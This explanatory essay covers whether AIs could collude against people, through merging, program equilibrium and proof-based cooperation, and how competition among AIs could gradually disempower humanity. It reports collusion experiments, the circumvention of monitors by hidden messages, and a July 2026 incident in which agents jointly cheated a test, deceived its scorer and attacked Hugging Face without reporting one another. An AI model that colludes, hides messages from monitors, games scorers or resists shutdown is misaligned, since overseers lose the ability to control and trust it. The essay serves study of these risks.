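AIs strong enough to hold one another back might also be able to make a deal. The main decelerationist reply to the balance-of-power argument is that they would, dividing the world among themselves and leaving people out. This would be collusion, in which AIs cooperate against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. The AIs would not have to like one another or want the same things, but each would have to trust the others to keep the deal. Most of the dispute is about whether that trust is possible.

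### Trading and merging

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) suggested that AIs could solve the problem of trust by merging, and compared them with companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides information from the other. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but they then have to make sure that the people running the larger firm serve its owners. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third that pursued the goals of both.

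In the simplest version, each AI has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. If the two functions are *U*₁ and *U*₂, the new AI maximises

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how strong a bargaining position the first AI had. Both hand over everything they control, and no court has to enforce the deal because neither party is left to break it.

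An example shows what such a deal is worth. Suppose two AIs and humanity share resources worth 100, and the AIs could certainly push people aside by acting together. They could then split everything or fight over it. A fight would destroy 30, and each AI would have an even chance of winning the remaining 70.

| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present order continues | 40 | 40 | 20 |
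| The AIs take over and keep their deal | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The AIs take over and then fight | 35 on average | 35 on average | 0 |

If the AIs can trust each other, both gain 10 by taking over. If they expect to fight each other afterwards, both would lose 5 by taking over, so people are safe. But this protection depends on the AIs having a lot to lose. If the present order gave each AI a payoff of only 5, even a takeover followed by a war would leave them better off, and they would hardly need to trust each other.

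In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai concluded that Hanson's hope for a shared legal system would probably fail, because AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also concluded that merging would be hard between an AI that lets people switch it off or change it and one that doesn't, because the second AI would be giving people the power to stop it from pursuing its goals. If merging brings power, AIs that accept human control would be at a disadvantage.

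Today's AIs can't merge in this way. A language model has no utility function that anyone could read off and add to another's, and nobody knows how to build a successor that reliably pursues a chosen goal, which is much of the alignment problem. Dai's argument is therefore about AIs that understand their own goals far better than anyone understands an AI's goals now. Until such AIs exist, AIs would have to rely on ordinary promises, which they can break.

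### Who gets to make the deal

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that several superintelligences of comparable ability could coordinate without including people. They might build one successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. The supplement also says it isn't obvious that there will be several such AIs.

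A companion page, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, compares the situation to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children offer rewards from a chest of treasure to anyone who reports a plot. The rewards work only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

The children's problem comes down to a comparison. Suppose an AI can earn a reward *R* by reporting a plot. If it joins instead, the plot succeeds with probability *p* and brings it a share worth *S*. Leaving aside any punishment for failure, it reports if

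*R* > *pS*.

Suppose the reward for reporting a plot is 10 and the AI's share of a successful plot is 1,000. If the plot has a 0.5% chance of working, joining is worth only 5, so the AI reports it. If the chance is 5%, joining is worth 50, so the AI joins. People can raise the reward, *R*, or use better security to lower the plot's chance of working, *p*, but *p* grows as AIs become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the temptation to join would be greatest if people used misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Once people succeeded, no later plot by the misaligned AIs could work, so those AIs would have a strong reason to act just before then.

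This still leaves open why the AIs would choose one another as partners. Suppose two AIs and humanity must divide 100, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. The AIs agree to take 50 each. People can then offer the first AI 60 and keep 40, which leaves both better off. The second AI can reply by offering the first 70, and so on. Whatever the division, some pair could gain by making a different deal, so a party left out of the first deal may still be part of a later one.

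People lose this bargaining power if an AI allied with them still couldn't defeat the other AI, or if AIs can make binding promises to each other that they can't make to people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) argues that people might also lose out because AIs could negotiate much faster with one another than with people. It imagines a tribe whose land two hostile colonial powers both want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help each side trick the other. But the two powers share a long history and meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Each soon learns of the scheme and makes the other a better offer than the tribe can.

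The analogy is persuasive about speed but weaker on what the tribe can offer, because the colonisers already had their own armies and ships, whereas AIs now depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A commenter on the essay also points out that some AIs would probably be partly aligned with people. Their shared interest in human welfare would give them a common cause, as democracy did for many of the Allies in the Second World War. The misaligned AIs would have only their opposition in common, so their alliance might be less stable.

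### The Hotz–Yudkowsky debate

In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, debated Yudkowsky on YouTube. Hotz asked why a conflict would be between humans and machines when humans mostly fight one another. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would see that fighting wastes resources and find a way to avoid it. He compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and superintelligences to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons could outweigh the suns if the suns worked together.

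The disagreement narrowed to whether two superintelligences could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they face only once. Hotz, who blogs as geohot, explained his view in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", as neural networks are now, and thought that such systems could never prove to each other that they will cooperate. He was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time could not do this. He also noted that the known solutions let each side read the other's source code, which is what a negotiator would least want to reveal. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would have a strong motive to solve the problem and would be clever enough to do it.

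Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated, asked why this would save people even if Hotz was right. Hotz's alternative was a world in which AIs fight one another endlessly, and he seemed content with that, which is odd because people would be living amid the fighting. Whether AIs can trust one another still matters a good deal, because without that trust, they have less reason to start a takeover together.

### How two programs can trust each other

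The solution that Hotz doubted goes back to *Program Equilibrium*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Suppose two AIs have agreed on a pact. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 point if both betray it. If only one betrays it, that AI gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so in an ordinary one-off game both betray.

In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each player chooses a computer program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. One such program, here called Match, keeps the pact if the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. The table gives the first AI's points, followed by the second's.

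| First AI's program | Second AI uses Match | Second AI always betrays | Second AI always keeps the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Always betray | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Always keep the pact | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Match is a program that keeps the pact with an exact copy of itself and betrays any other program. If the second AI uses Match, the first gets 3 by also using Match, 1 if it always betrays and 0 if it always keeps the pact. No other program can do better than Match, because Match would betray it. The same is true for the second AI, so neither gains by changing its program, which makes this a program equilibrium. The two AIs cooperate even in a single round, without goodwill or a court to enforce the pact. Cooperation is not guaranteed, however, because two programs that always betray are also stable.

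Match is also fragile, since one extra space in the other program's text makes it break the pact. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and elsewhere found a sturdier version, which keeps the pact if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will keep it too. Two such programs keep the pact with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs keep the pact". If it is provable, each program will find the proof and keep the pact, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs keep the pact.

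Such a program is hard to exploit. If the other program always betrays, no sound proof exists that it will keep a pact, so the first program's search fails and it betrays as well. The mathematician Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited time to search.

### Whether neural networks meet the conditions

For any of this to work, each AI must be able to see the other's decision procedure and predict what it will do. It must also know that the other AI will use the procedure it saw, and that nobody will change that procedure before then.

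Neural networks meet none of these conditions today. Nobody can use the billions of numbers in a large model to prove what it will do in a negotiation. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions and on everything it has read during the task, so two identical networks may act differently. A company that showed a rival its model would be giving away its most valuable property, and the rival would have no easy way to check that the company was running that model. Hotz is right about present systems, and his objection applies to any future system that is equally hard to interpret.

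AIs could strike deals without showing each other how they work by leaving the bargaining to small, readable programs. These programs would meet on a neutral computer that reveals only the final agreement. An AI might still ignore what its program agreed to. If the deal concerns digital money, the neutral computer can hold the money until both sides have done their part, but it can't do the same with an army or a power station.

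The other way is to do without proof. Suppose each AI predicts the other's move correctly with probability *q*, and keeps the pact only if it expects the other to. An AI that keeps the pact then gets 3 points if the other reads it correctly and 0 if not, so its average is 3*q*. An AI that betrays gets 1 if the other reads it correctly and 5 if not, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. Keeping the pact pays better when

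3*q* > 5 − 4*q*,

which means when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and an AI with a lot to gain from betrayal would try hard to be misread. But it shows that Hotz set the bar too high by asking for proof. Trust among AIs could come from fairly good prediction, which people also rely on when they make deals.

### Copies and repeated dealings

Two copies of one model could cooperate without reading each other's code. If both face the same choice with similar instructions, each can expect the other to decide as it does. In the formula above, *q* becomes the chance that the two make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. If the copies share a goal, they face no dilemma.

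*A Common-Sense Case* extends the argument from copies of one AI to superintelligences from different developers. It argues that there are far fewer ways to think well than badly, so the best reasoners would converge on similar methods and could predict one another, while people would be left out because they can't reason that way. But having similar methods is a much weaker basis for prediction than being copies. Two excellent chess players may use very similar methods and still not know each other's next move, especially when each is trying to surprise the other.

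Tacit collusion depends on the same parties dealing with each other many times. Firms that set prices every week can keep them high without speaking to each other, because each knows that cutting its price will start a price war. Suppose there is always a probability *d* of another round, and one betrayal ends cooperation for good. With the payoffs above, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while a betrayal is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal when *d* is 0.5 or more.

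Algorithms can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. The finding that AIs can harm customers together without a plan is well supported, but it doesn't carry over easily to a takeover. The programs interacted repeatedly, so each could be punished later for a price cut, whereas a successful surprise attack leaves no later round in which to punish the attacker.

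### Making collusion hard

Drexler, who expected AI to develop as a collection of services, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can use very capable AIs without letting them conspire. Developers would give each AI a narrow task, use systems with different designs and training, and give them no memory of earlier exchanges. One AI might propose a vaccine design, while several others looked for flaws in it and were rewarded for each one they found. An AI that tried to cheat could not predict which others would check its work or whether they would cooperate, and without memory of earlier exchanges, the AIs could not build trust with one another.

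Adding checkers helps if they are independent. If each of ten checkers has an 80% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all ten join is about 11%. But ten checkers that run on one model may all make the same decision, in which case the chance is 80%. Correlated failure therefore weakens Drexler's plan as much as it weakens the balance of power.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that using AIs to monitor one another would work. They argue in their supplement that if people can't get one AI to do good work for them, adding more is unlikely to help and brings new ways to fail. A monitor has to be clever enough to spot the tricks of the AI it watches, but not so clever that it becomes a danger itself. They also say that separately trained models can already send one another hidden messages.

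Their argument is strongest against a plan to control superintelligences indefinitely. It is less convincing for AIs near human level, where a plot might have little chance of success and a modest reward could be enough to make reporting it worthwhile. The larger problem for Drexler's plan is commercial. Customers get more use from agents that have long memories, take on broad tasks and can message other agents, and the protection he proposes requires giving up some of that usefulness.

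### What AIs could gain from people

AIs that could conspire against people might still prefer to make deals with them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with different goals usually trade or help each other, avoid conflict, or ignore each other. It offers this as an answer to Bostrom's parable, in which sparrows decide to raise an owl as their servant before they know how to tame one.

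This describes both sides as powerful, so it reassures people only while people remain powerful. The same limit applies to Salib and Goldstein's case for trade, as one of them agreed in an online discussion of their paper. In the example with 100 units of resources, trade with people helps if it makes the present order worth more than 50 to each AI. If people produced enough to raise each AI's share from 40 to 55, neither AI would gain from the takeover, even if the AIs trusted each other completely.

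### Experiments on collusion

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, by Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), had language models act as sellers in a simulated market. Sellers that could message one another colluded more, and some models colluded more readily than others. Sellers have an obvious motive to raise prices together, so collusion would be more worrying among agents whose only assigned job is to help the whole group.

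*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of agents that shared out software tasks, scheduled meetings or arranged patient transfers between hospitals. The agents discussed each job before acting. The researchers measured each agent's regret, the points it lost by not making its best available choice. If two agents lose 2 points each on average while the rest of the team lose 5 each, the pair has an advantage of 3.

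The researchers gave two agents on each team a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that talked only in public. They told the pair nothing about colluding in one condition, and told them to maximise their own combined reward in the other. A separate language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed when they had the private channel.

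| Change from teams without a private channel | Not told to collude | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage through its actions | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| The collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting. The count alone is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to come out ahead or behind, 11 or more of the 19 would come out ahead about 32% of the time. The chance of 15 or more, the count when agents were told to collude, is about 1%, so the effect of that instruction looks real. In the example of unprompted messages that they print, one agent tells the other which school poster job it is taking so that they don't both do the same one, which looks more like teamwork than conspiracy. The researchers also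 acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

Agents that were willing to collude didn't always succeed. Some made plans to collude in their messages but then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital task, a pair's success depended heavily on whether it included the agent that controlled shared supplies. When the researchers told such a pair to sabotage the work even if this harmed the pair itself, the team's regret rose from less than 0.1 in normal operation to between 0.16 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of ordinary hospital departments often had too little power to do much. Reading the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly, which supports Drexler's view that the design of a system matters. But most of the teams ran on copies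 of a single model, so the study is a poor guide to how AIs from rival companies would behave.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated on a cybersecurity test that they were supposed to work on separately, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators found no agent that alerted OpenAI, as Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

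The incident shows that large-scale cooperation against a developer's wishes can arise without anyone asking for it. According to Basu, only a handful of the agents considered reporting the others, which weakens the case for plans that rely on agents to report one another, at least if nobody trains or rewards them to do so. That finding is limited because the outside investigators examined a narrow part of the episode in a few days and relied on AI agents to read much of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of those investigators, describes the cooperation as a joint effort to cheat on the test and deceive its automatic scorer.

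The agents came from one developer and shared that aim, so they had little to bargain over. Their silence shouldn't be counted as 1,200 independent decisions, and it isn't direct evidence of whether AIs with different goals would make a deal. A more direct test would use agents from rival companies, give them conflicting goals, and offer each a reward for reporting the others.

People also disagree about why the agents helped one another. Basu describes some as giving up their own chance of success for the group, which looks like loyalty. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reads it as self-interest. In *Help peer*, he quotes an agent that noticed helping another would not benefit its own task, but helped because the group might find a method everyone could use. If Goedecke is right, such agents would stop cooperating once their interests diverged, though a group that large could easily contain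 both motives. Goedecke also reports that the agents, whose shared message board was open to anyone, came to suspect an impostor among them.

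## How competition could displace people without any AI seeking power

People could lose control of the future even if no AI sought power and no two AIs conspired. In this version of the argument, most AIs do roughly what their owners ask, but companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. The rivalry among AIs that accelerationists hope will keep people safe instead causes the harm, and a balance of power gives no protection because no AI is trying to upset it.

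### One person or many, one AI or many

Alignment research mostly asks how one person can get one AI to do what that person wants. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) called this single/single delegation and described three harder cases, which differ in how many people hand over a task and how many AIs take it on.

| Who gives the task | One AI system | Many AI systems |
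|---|---|---|
| One person | Single/single: a lawyer asks an assistant to draft a contract | Single/multi: a shipping company runs a separate AI for each port |
| Many people | Multi/single: several countries share an AI that manages a river | Multi/multi: thousands of firms run AIs that trade with one another |

An institution counts as one person here if its members agree well enough for an AI to treat them as one.

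Critch and Krueger expected success in the simplest case, where one person directs one AI, to lead quickly to the hardest, where many people direct many AIs. Once somebody can direct a powerful AI, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to build their own. Events since 2020 have borne this out, as several companies now sell capable AI agents and millions of people give them instructions that often conflict.

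The two left open whether people could manage such a world without new technical tools. Countries have cooperated over technology before. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and 14 years later governments agreed to ban them in the Montreal Protocol. That was quick for a treaty, but AI companies go through many generations of models in 14 years.

One danger on their list is economic displacement. Suppose people set up companies that run without human staff, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient, and similar companies later take over mining, oil drilling and forestry. If these companies could sustain and expand an economy on their own, people would have nothing the economy needed, and so no way to bargain over what it did. Nobody would have decided to build this economy, so nobody would have been responsible for making it safe.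 People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and industries run without regard for those conditions could wipe them out without attacking anyone, through pollution or by using up land and water.

### The production web

Andrew Critch later illustrated this danger with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that studies a company's accounts, messages and office politics and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies in almost every industry adopt it, and the companies without it begin to fall behind.

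The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another. Some supply materials, others put up buildings or run power plants, and a new kind of manufacturer uses robots to make almost anything. Together they can produce everything they need. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years its companies have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

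At this stage people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Competition law doesn't help because it is based on harm to consumers, and consumers aren't worse off. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer have any reason to please people and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

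Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, trading programs bring about the same result in about two years. The outcome is the same whichever jobs are automated first, because competition rewards whoever produces more, faster.

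Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay behind. Similarly, shutting down or correcting one AI company would achieve little if another took its place, so he wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve each AI.

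### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano asked what had happened to the shareholders. An automated company that worked for its owners would also replace its staff, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as it could, but it would then pay out the profits or spend them as its owners wished. Competition may force companies to produce a great deal, but it doesn't determine who benefits.

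An AI chief executive aligned with its company's owners would tell the board if the company stopped benefiting them. It would also work as hard to secure food or clean air, if either ran short, as it had worked to build factories. The AIs in Critch's story do neither, so Christiano saw the story as an ordinary failure of alignment between each AI and its owner, repeated across many companies.

Christiano also doubted that companies would gain much by ignoring people. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. He estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third.) The investor would still be thousands of times richer than before. On these figures,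 the expense of looking after people is too small to determine which companies win.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that companies would give it up a little at a time. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law may forbid one.

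To show how small losses build up, Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if nobody repairs the losses. At that rate, a company that corrected its AI every thousand decisions would lose at most about 10% between corrections.

Christiano disagreed, arguing that an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they want is a clear case of misalignment. Another participant added that a few governments control most of the world's AI industry, and that if their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone was about to die, they would have the motive and the power to make a deal, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another. Critch was less confident, and put the chance of extinction this century through a race of this kind between two or more cultures at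 10% or higher, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3% at most.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "alignment". An AI that stops consulting the board because its owners told it to is obeying them, but it may not be doing what is good for them. A more practical question is how much effort it takes to check an AI. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the technology would be good enough, and the danger would be that competition would lead companies to skip the check. If checking an AI took a large fraction of the effort of training it, the technical problem would still be unsolved, and Christiano would be right to put it first.

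His reply also works better for owners than for everyone else. An aligned chief executive warns shareholders, but shareholders may be content with an economy that doesn't need other people. Somebody who owns nothing and has lost their job would need a government that still protected their interests.

### Natural selection among AIs

Critch's story needs a reason why companies with less human oversight would keep winning, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) offers one based on evolution. Natural selection takes place wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs meet all three conditions, even though they have no genes, because companies train them for different jobs, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

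Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that the first can't. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the less obvious example of an AI that helps engineers build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. The paper counts this AI as selfish because it leaves people with less control, even though the engineers might be delighted with it.

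A small advantage can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose 1% of AIs are unconstrained and their number grows by 12% each period, while the number of constrained AIs grows by 10%. There is 1 unconstrained AI for every 99 constrained ones at the start, so after *n* periods the ratio of unconstrained to constrained AIs is

(1/99) × (1.12/1.10)^*n*.

The two kinds are equally common when this equals 1, after about 255 periods. The table shows how that time changes with the size of the advantage and the length of a period.

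| Growth of unconstrained AIs per period | Periods until they make up half | If a period is a month | If a period is a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never | Never |
| 10.5% | 1,013 | 84 years | 2.8 years |
| 12% | 255 | 21 years | Under 9 months |
| 20% | 53 | 4.4 years | Under 2 months |

Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take. Human generations last decades, but AIs could eventually design and release successors within hours.

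Taken literally, the 12% example would require the total number of AIs to grow about 70-billionfold in 255 periods, and nobody could build enough chips for that. But the shares depend only on the ratio of 1.12 to 1.10, so they would be the same if the total stayed fixed and each kind of AI could spread only by taking chips from the other.

The same arithmetic shows how people could stop it. If constraints did not slow growth, the unconstrained share would stay at 1%. It would shrink if customers preferred AIs that obey the law, as many businesses presumably do, since they are liable for what their AIs do. Inspectors could also cancel the unconstrained AIs' advantage by finding and removing just 1.8% of them each period. That is a modest target for ordinary lawbreaking, but it may be hard to meet with AIs that spread because they are good at not getting caught.

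Developers can also choose which AIs produce the next generation, as farmers do when they breed from their calmest cattle. If developers went back to a tested model every 50 periods, resetting the share of unconstrained AIs to 1%, that share would never rise above about 2.4%. This works only while developers control which AIs are reproduced. They lose that control if AIs design their own successors unsupervised, or if people spread modified copies of an open-weight model that no company can recall.

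Hendrycks cites chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games and became far stronger, but nobody can read its reasoning in the same way. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the winning programs harm people. Another of his examples even suggests that competition can help people. Microsoft used its market power to push Internet Explorer, but users eventually abandoned it for browsers that worked better.

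Hendrycks also cites Fisher's theorem to explain why a varied population of AIs would adapt quickly. The e/acc *Notes* used the same theorem to argue against regulation. Both sides accept the mechanism, but they disagree about whether people will like what it selects.

### Gradual disempowerment

Selection among AIs is one way for people to lose influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the account to society as a whole. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. If AI removes the need for human work, institutions may drift away from human interests even if every AI does what somebody asked.

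In the economy, the two reasons support each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60% for more than a century. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. This can happen faster if people expect automation, because students and employers won't want to invest in skills that AI may soon make worthless.

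Several years of rising wages may be poor evidence that workers are safe from being replaced. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI has taken over the last human tasks.

Governments have relied on people in similar ways. They needed educated workers to tax and willing soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and they sometimes refuse. A government that taxed AI companies for its revenue and used AI for policing would need much less from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue. Those states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to have less say.

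The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so one that killed off its followers would disappear too. If AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people spread most of the material, but the case shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one company's AI to another's without either company wanting it.

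Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may not protect people from the economy, and voters may not protect them from the government, because influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and public opinion. A remedy in one of these areas can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them.

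In a mild outcome, people could grow richer while their share of the economy and of important decisions shrinks towards zero. They might hardly notice, but a permanent loss of control would still be an existential catastrophe. In a severe outcome, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities too expensive even though the economy is booming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the severe path from widespread use of AI to people who can no longer afford to live. It concludes that changing the AIs themselves would not be enough, and that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

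*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a less orderly decline, in which many smaller harms could make one another worse. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI has limitless ambitions. For example, unemployed voters might need their government to act just when AI-written disinformation makes it harder for them to agree on what it should do. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

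The evidence for gradual disempowerment is stronger on how ordinary people gained influence than on whether they would lose it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore outlast a government's dependence on ordinary taxpayers, at least in part. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, pay income tax and serve in its army. No country has yet had a government that needs none of these from its citizens, so we don't know what would happen in one.

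### Whether people would let it happen

Before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* had raised two objections to arguments of this type. The first was that, as far as was known, competition that hurt all the competitors had never threatened humanity's existence. The second was that AI might reduce destructive competition, for example by giving rivals better information about who is ahead in an arms race, since rivals race hardest when the outcome is uncertain. The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it looks, because all past competitors needed other people, and the argument is about competitors that no longer do.

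Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In these scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse, as when AI companies use their profits to win more political power. Real societies also produce feedback in the opposite direction. People who lose their jobs or freedom organise, and their resistance can change how a technology develops.

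Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were because many of them are highly skilled professionals. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, since the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies. He thinks such varied outcomes are more likely than a worldwide and permanent loss of influence.

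He also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. People who expect AI to take everyone's place might then act to prevent it, which would make the prediction false.

This is a fair criticism of scenarios that run smoothly from start to finish, but resistance can fail. Factory owners kept installing looms, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was mostly short-lived. The screenwriters had power because studios needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make revolt much harder. Jedlička accepts that governments might suppress an uprising and that some countries could end up in roughly the situation the gradual scenarios describe.

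National differences also have mixed effects. They help people see which policies work and make it harder for one mistake to spread everywhere. But in Critch's story, they drive the race, because companies move to whichever country has the fewest requirements. Which effect is stronger depends heavily on whether a country that protects its people can stay rich and safe while others don't protect theirs.

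### The accelerationist reply

Accelerationists can answer that people have made similar warnings before. Farming once employed most workers in what are now rich countries. Machines replaced nearly all of those workers, and their descendants have better-paid jobs. Competition between companies lowered the price of food, clothing and light, even though the companies were trying to make money. On this view, AI is the next step in Andreessen's "upward spiral", and people who slow it down will mostly keep others poor.

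Earlier machines all still needed people to run them or left other work that only people could do. That is why workers' share of American income could stay near 60% through large changes in technology. An AI that can do any job for less than a person's living expenses would break this pattern. Horses are the usual cautionary example. Railways and growing cities created more work for them in the nineteenth century, but their numbers collapsed once engines could do nearly all of it.

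Unlike horses, people own the companies that build AI and choose many of the governments that regulate them, so they could direct some of the gains to themselves. Suppose workers receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces, and AI then raises output to 1,000 while wages fall to zero. A tax of 6% on output would replace every lost wage, and a tax of 60% would pay people ten times what they used to earn. Christiano's example of the investor suggests that a country could afford the smaller tax for a very long time without falling far behind.

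The difficulty would therefore be keeping the tax in place, rather than finding the money, because people would have lost the leverage workers have traditionally used to win such policies. A strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on anyone. Votes would still count as long as officials, courts and police acted on them, but AI would increasingly do the work of those institutions. The tax could last indefinitely if that AI faithfully carried out the law, but if it obeyed only those who controlled the government or the largest companies, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

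Ownership has similar limits. It protects people who hold shares or land, as long as courts enforce their claims, but does nothing for those who have only their labour to sell. Spreading ownership widely before wages fall would help, because people would then hold a legal claim that they don't have to win from a government every year. It would also be much easier to agree on this while companies still need workers and politicians still need the taxes workers pay.

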